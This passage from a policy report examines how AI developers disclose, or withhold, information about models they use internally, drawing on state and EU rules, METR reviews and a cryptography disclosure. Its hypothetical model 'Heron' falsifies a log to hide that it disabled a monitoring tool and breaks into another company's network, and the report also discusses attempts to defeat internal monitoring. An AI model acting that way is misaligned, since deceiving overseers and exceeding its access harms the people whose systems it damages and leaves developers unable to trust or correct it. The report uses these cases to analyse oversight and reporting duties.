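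Neither reading gives the government much control over a model that stays internal. If a company plans no release, the 30-day period never starts. Export controls restrict transfers to foreign countries and people, so they are a less obvious way to control a model that never leaves the company.

Britain also relies on developers to give AISI access to their models voluntarily. AISI has no power to demand a model or stop a release. But it publishes many of its results with the models' names, so the British public can see much more of what government testers found than the American public can.

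### One model under all the rules

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company has signed the EU Code but has no testing agreement with CAISI or AISI. From 1 February to 31 July 2027, its staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use Heron for programming and research. The company then retires the model, and no outsider has used it. Six months is realistic, since OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for that long before releasing it, as Pistillo notes.

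During this period, Heron causes two incidents. In April, it falsifies a log to hide from its developer that it has switched off a monitoring tool. In May, it breaks into another company's network and does $5 million of damage, but does not deceive its developer. The table shows the resulting duties. The EU column assumes that internal use in Dublin counts as placing Heron on the market.

| Event | California | New York | EU, if the Act covers Heron |
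|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Publish a framework | Publish a framework and file a disclosure statement | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| Start of internal use | Follow the framework | Follow the framework | Full risk assessment, then a Model Report to the AI Office |
| Six months of internal use | Summary of any risk assessment every three months | Summary of any risk assessment every three months | Further light tests, and a new report if the risks change |
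| Falsified log | Report within 15 days if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours on the same condition | No report unless serious harm follows |
| Break-in | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report within five days if the breach is serious |
| Retirement without release | No public transparency report | No public transparency report | Public summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

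If the Act doesn't cover purely internal use, and the company never planned to sell Heron in the EU, none of the duties in the last column apply. If the company had planned to sell the model and changed its mind in July, it would have had to notify the Commission and test Heron during development. But the Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market, so the AI Office might never receive one.

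In the two American states, the amount of testing required depends on the company's own framework. If the company promises in its framework to run a hacking test before wide internal use, and Heron does alarmingly well, the company must apply whatever safeguards the framework prescribes and summarise the assessment for both states. Neither state's office can order it to stop using Heron. If the company promises only a general review by managers, the summaries may contain no test scores.

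The public would see very little. It could read the framework, which might not mention Heron, and find the company's name on New York's list of registered developers. If the falsified log counts as a critical safety incident, California would normally include it in the anonymous totals of its January 2028 report, about nine months later. CAISI and AISI would have nothing to publish unless the company had invited them to test the model.

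If the company let ten American banks use Heron in June to look for flaws in their software, it would be deploying the model under both state laws. It would then have to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the day the banks got access. It would not have to publish these summaries if it gave Heron to METR only for testing.

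## What should developers disclose about models they do not release?

In the Heron example, the company could obey every law and the public would still learn almost nothing about the model. Developers can choose to disclose more, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to include. The paper points out that neither California's law nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use developers should make public.

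The paper covers any model that staff use for sensitive work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. This includes models on public sale, since a mistake in that work can do the same damage whether or not the model is public. With unreleased models, outsiders also have trouble judging what the strongest ones can do, and therefore what a thief could do with them.

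### Four kinds of information

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on tests relevant to AI research, share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can notice jumps in ability and track the pace of progress | Rivals learn about the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human direction, how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can estimate how much damage an error could do | Rivals learn about workflows, and critics may object to them |
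| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of behaviour tests | Experts can point out weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model could use the details to avoid detection |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether the company is prepared | The company may avoid examining itself closely if it has to publish what it finds |

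For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. This works better for some risks than for others. For example, a company could announce that internal models' share of its computing had grown by half without saying how many chips it used. That would protect the details of its strategy, but rivals would still see the shift and might respond by putting more computing into their own research. The researchers therefore recommend reporting such figures only in confidence if publishing them could intensify a race.

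Among safety mitigations, the paper distinguishes training methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually describe its training methods without exposing a specific weakness, but a detailed account of its monitoring could help someone evade it. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI after a three-week test by one of its own employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A company can announce such a test without revealing much, and it can publish the vulnerabilities after fixing them.

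Embarrassment is harder to avoid, because confidentiality limits the damage to a company's reputation but can't stop a regulator from disapproving. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies still benefit from finding problems early. They also warn that a company could justify its own practices by pointing to weaker ones that its rivals have disclosed.

For companies unwilling to answer every question, the paper recommends starting with four:

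- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- Broadly, how do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Only the second question concerns capability, and a company can answer it without publishing a score. The fourth question matters because unnoticed errors or sabotage could affect the next model.

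Charnock and colleagues want developers to write a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card because the section would miss internal work unconnected to a release. Maheshwari and colleagues similarly recommend a report for each substantially more capable or riskier model that a company starts using internally. They would have companies share most information about possible misuse by employees confidentially with regulators.

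The main weakness of both proposals is that outsiders can't check the reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because the law requires them to publish a safety framework that others can later cite against them. This requirement deters false statements only if someone has a realistic chance of discovering them.

### Existence, scores and methods

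A developer with an unreleased model has to decide whether to disclose the model's existence, its test scores, its outputs, or the methods behind them. It can disclose some of these and withhold others. For example, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, so outsiders could study the model's work without being able to use the model.

Of all the facts a developer could disclose about an unreleased model, its existence usually reveals the least. METR's autumn study of Anthropic refers to three unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Competitors can learn something about the company's pace from these dates, but not how to build the models. Officials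 and journalists can learn that the models exist and ask about them.

Scores for unreleased models can change the public's view of progress. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument no longer holds up given the results for internal models.

Even one number can reveal more than it seems to. In July 2026, METR (2026) took a published figure, an eightfold increase in the average amount of code Anthropic's contributors produced, and estimated how much more productive its researchers had become. In the simplest version of the calculation,

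U = M^β

where U is the overall gain in productivity, M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If that share was 40%, a hypothetical figure, the overall gain is 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

The full formula also includes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace other research work. The simple version sets it to 1. This assumption hardly matters for an eightfold increase in code, since changing the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 moves the result only from about 2.2 to 2.3. The estimate is too high if AI writes more code for the same job. Competitors can do this calculation too, so a company that publishes the figure for code also gives them a rough estimate of its researchers' productivity.

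Of the things a developer could disclose, its methods are the most useful to competitors and attackers, and often to anyone checking a claim. How much a developer must publish to be believed depends on the result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that an attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result, such as a faster theoretical attack on a cipher, may need a formal proof and an expert to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement.

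### Between silence and full publication

A private report to the government lets officials warn defenders or ask for changes without informing competitors. The report helps the public only if officials understand it and act on it. State laws already require summaries for some internal models, and a company could add test results and examples of the model's work to them.

Delaying disclosure works when publishing the information would be dangerous only for a limited time. For example, a company can describe a software flaw after users have installed the fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to and telling the public a little later. Delay is less useful for a training method that would still help competitors a year later.

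Reporting scores as ranges hides detail, but it can also hide progress. If a company reports results in ten-point bands, a rise from 61% to 69% doesn't show, while a rise from 69% to 71% looks like a jump. A lower bound covering several companies reveals less about each of them. In a study of February and March 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It estimated that the companies' best internal models probably had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which gave the public a rough idea of how strong these models were without ranking the companies.

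A company can also show its evidence to outsiders who then publish their judgement. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version, including five passages missing from the public one, and commented on the redactions. Readers couldn't see the redacted passages, but they didn't have to rely only on the company's account of them.

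### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement published by OpenAI, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the models and the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

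The companies did publish what most defenders need to know. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and the companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. Other organisations can do the same without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had described its attack on HAWK openly in July, but that attack put no production system at risk.

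The public cannot check the companies' statement that there is no immediate threat, though governments partly made up for this. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, and that it too saw no immediate threat. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* cites a Reuters report that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be right, but a bank cannot work out from them whether it has six months or five years to prepare.

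The companies did not name the algorithms, which also left people guessing. Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and that according to the Financial Times the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The companies could calm such fears by listing the safe algorithms, but each one they listed would narrow the search for attackers. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios on the same dilemma of how to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

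Attackers learned from the announcement that there was something to find. But two companies had already found weaknesses independently, so others probably would too. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If the same delay applied from the date of the announcement, a model capable of these discoveries might become available for anyone to download between April and July 2027, around the time the two companies finish moving their own systems. The delay could be longer, since AISI compared open-weight models with released ones and did not test for new attacks on cryptography. Even so, secrecy may stop protecting slower organisations before they have switched.

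Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports, citing The New York Times, that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend this research and that they appear to be continuing it. In their statement, the companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They do not mention an NSA request, so the public learned of a possible disagreement between the companies and the government only from a newspaper.

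### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

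The most important question Anthropic asked employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

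Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Questioning only the people whose answers suggest a high risk can lower the number of such answers but not raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

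The survey's wording may have influenced the answers too. Staff read in its title and opening lines that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities the company did not expect to see. METR also doubted, based on its own experiments, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

Anthropic's argument would have been incomplete even with better survey answers, because it tried to rule out only full automation of research, and partial automation could also be dangerous. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

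METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. An unreleased model has no record of public use, so its developer needs to publish stronger evidence to support the same conclusion.

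METR dropped two criticisms from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. METR then had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence. It still objected to the survey's answer options, small sample, wording and omission of partial automation, because more accurate reporting could not fix these problems. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and a lowest option such as "below 1%".

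METR began the formal review on 6 March and published it in May. The review did not apply to Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February. A thorough review can therefore be out of date for a company's internal models by the time it is published, which is an argument for starting a new report whenever staff get a substantially stronger model.

### What METR could say about faster research

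On 5 November, METR published two more reports on Anthropic, one of which compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other confidential data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But readers of the public report could not have discovered the problem, which METR found only because it had seen both versions.

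The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with considerable uncertainty.

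METR's evidence included scores for unreleased models, spending on AI agents, internal documents and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic cut some material from the report, which was about 100 pages long, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

The report also shows why a company's raw figures need independent interpretation. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the whole company. Anthropic had earlier reported an average fourfold productivity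 gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that well-informed employees would estimate the speedup in their work at closer to 1.5 times.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to justify when publication would help people carry out attacks. If Anthropic and OpenAI described their attacks on cryptography now, criminals and foreign governments could use them before others had replaced the vulnerable systems, and nobody could take the information back. This is a good reason to withhold the methods, but not to conceal that the weaknesses exist or which standards are safe.

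Concern about rivals can be used to justify withholding much more information. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the cuts to METR's report by citing both commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping others go faster, according to ETV Bharat. Since both are reasons to withhold information, outsiders can't tell which cuts Anthropic would have made for safety alone. A reviewer could reduce this problem by commenting on each cut.

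Companies also worry that competitors will copy them. Competitors who see a high score learn that something is possible, and they may put more money into it. But they can't learn from the score how to achieve it, and companies already publish scores for the models they sell. If several companies disclose their results together, as in METR's spring study, none of them gives up information while the others stay silent.

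### The case for openness

Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues that, without binding rules, transparency is the only workable check on AI companies. It notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. California and the EU now have binding rules, so transparency is no longer the only check. But those rules mostly send information about internal models to officials, and outside experts can't correct mistakes in reports that aren't shared with them.

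Commercial interests make developers' unchecked claims less trustworthy. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies trying to convince investors that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. Such a company has a reason to exaggerate its unreleased models' abilities to investors and play them down to regulators. Publishing results would not solve this on its own, because a company can choose which ones to publish. A reviewer also needs to see the results the company left out.

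Democratic oversight requires less detail than a scientific check. thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report, if necessary by subpoena, so that elected representatives can examine the evidence without competitors seeing it. But voters would then have to trust representatives who can't explain their reasons, and the speed of AI research affects people far beyond the companies doing it. To debate whether to slow that research, voters need to know roughly how fast the strongest models are improving and how far ahead of public models they are. METR's published estimate of the rate of improvement shows that a company can allow this level of disclosure without revealing how it trains its models.
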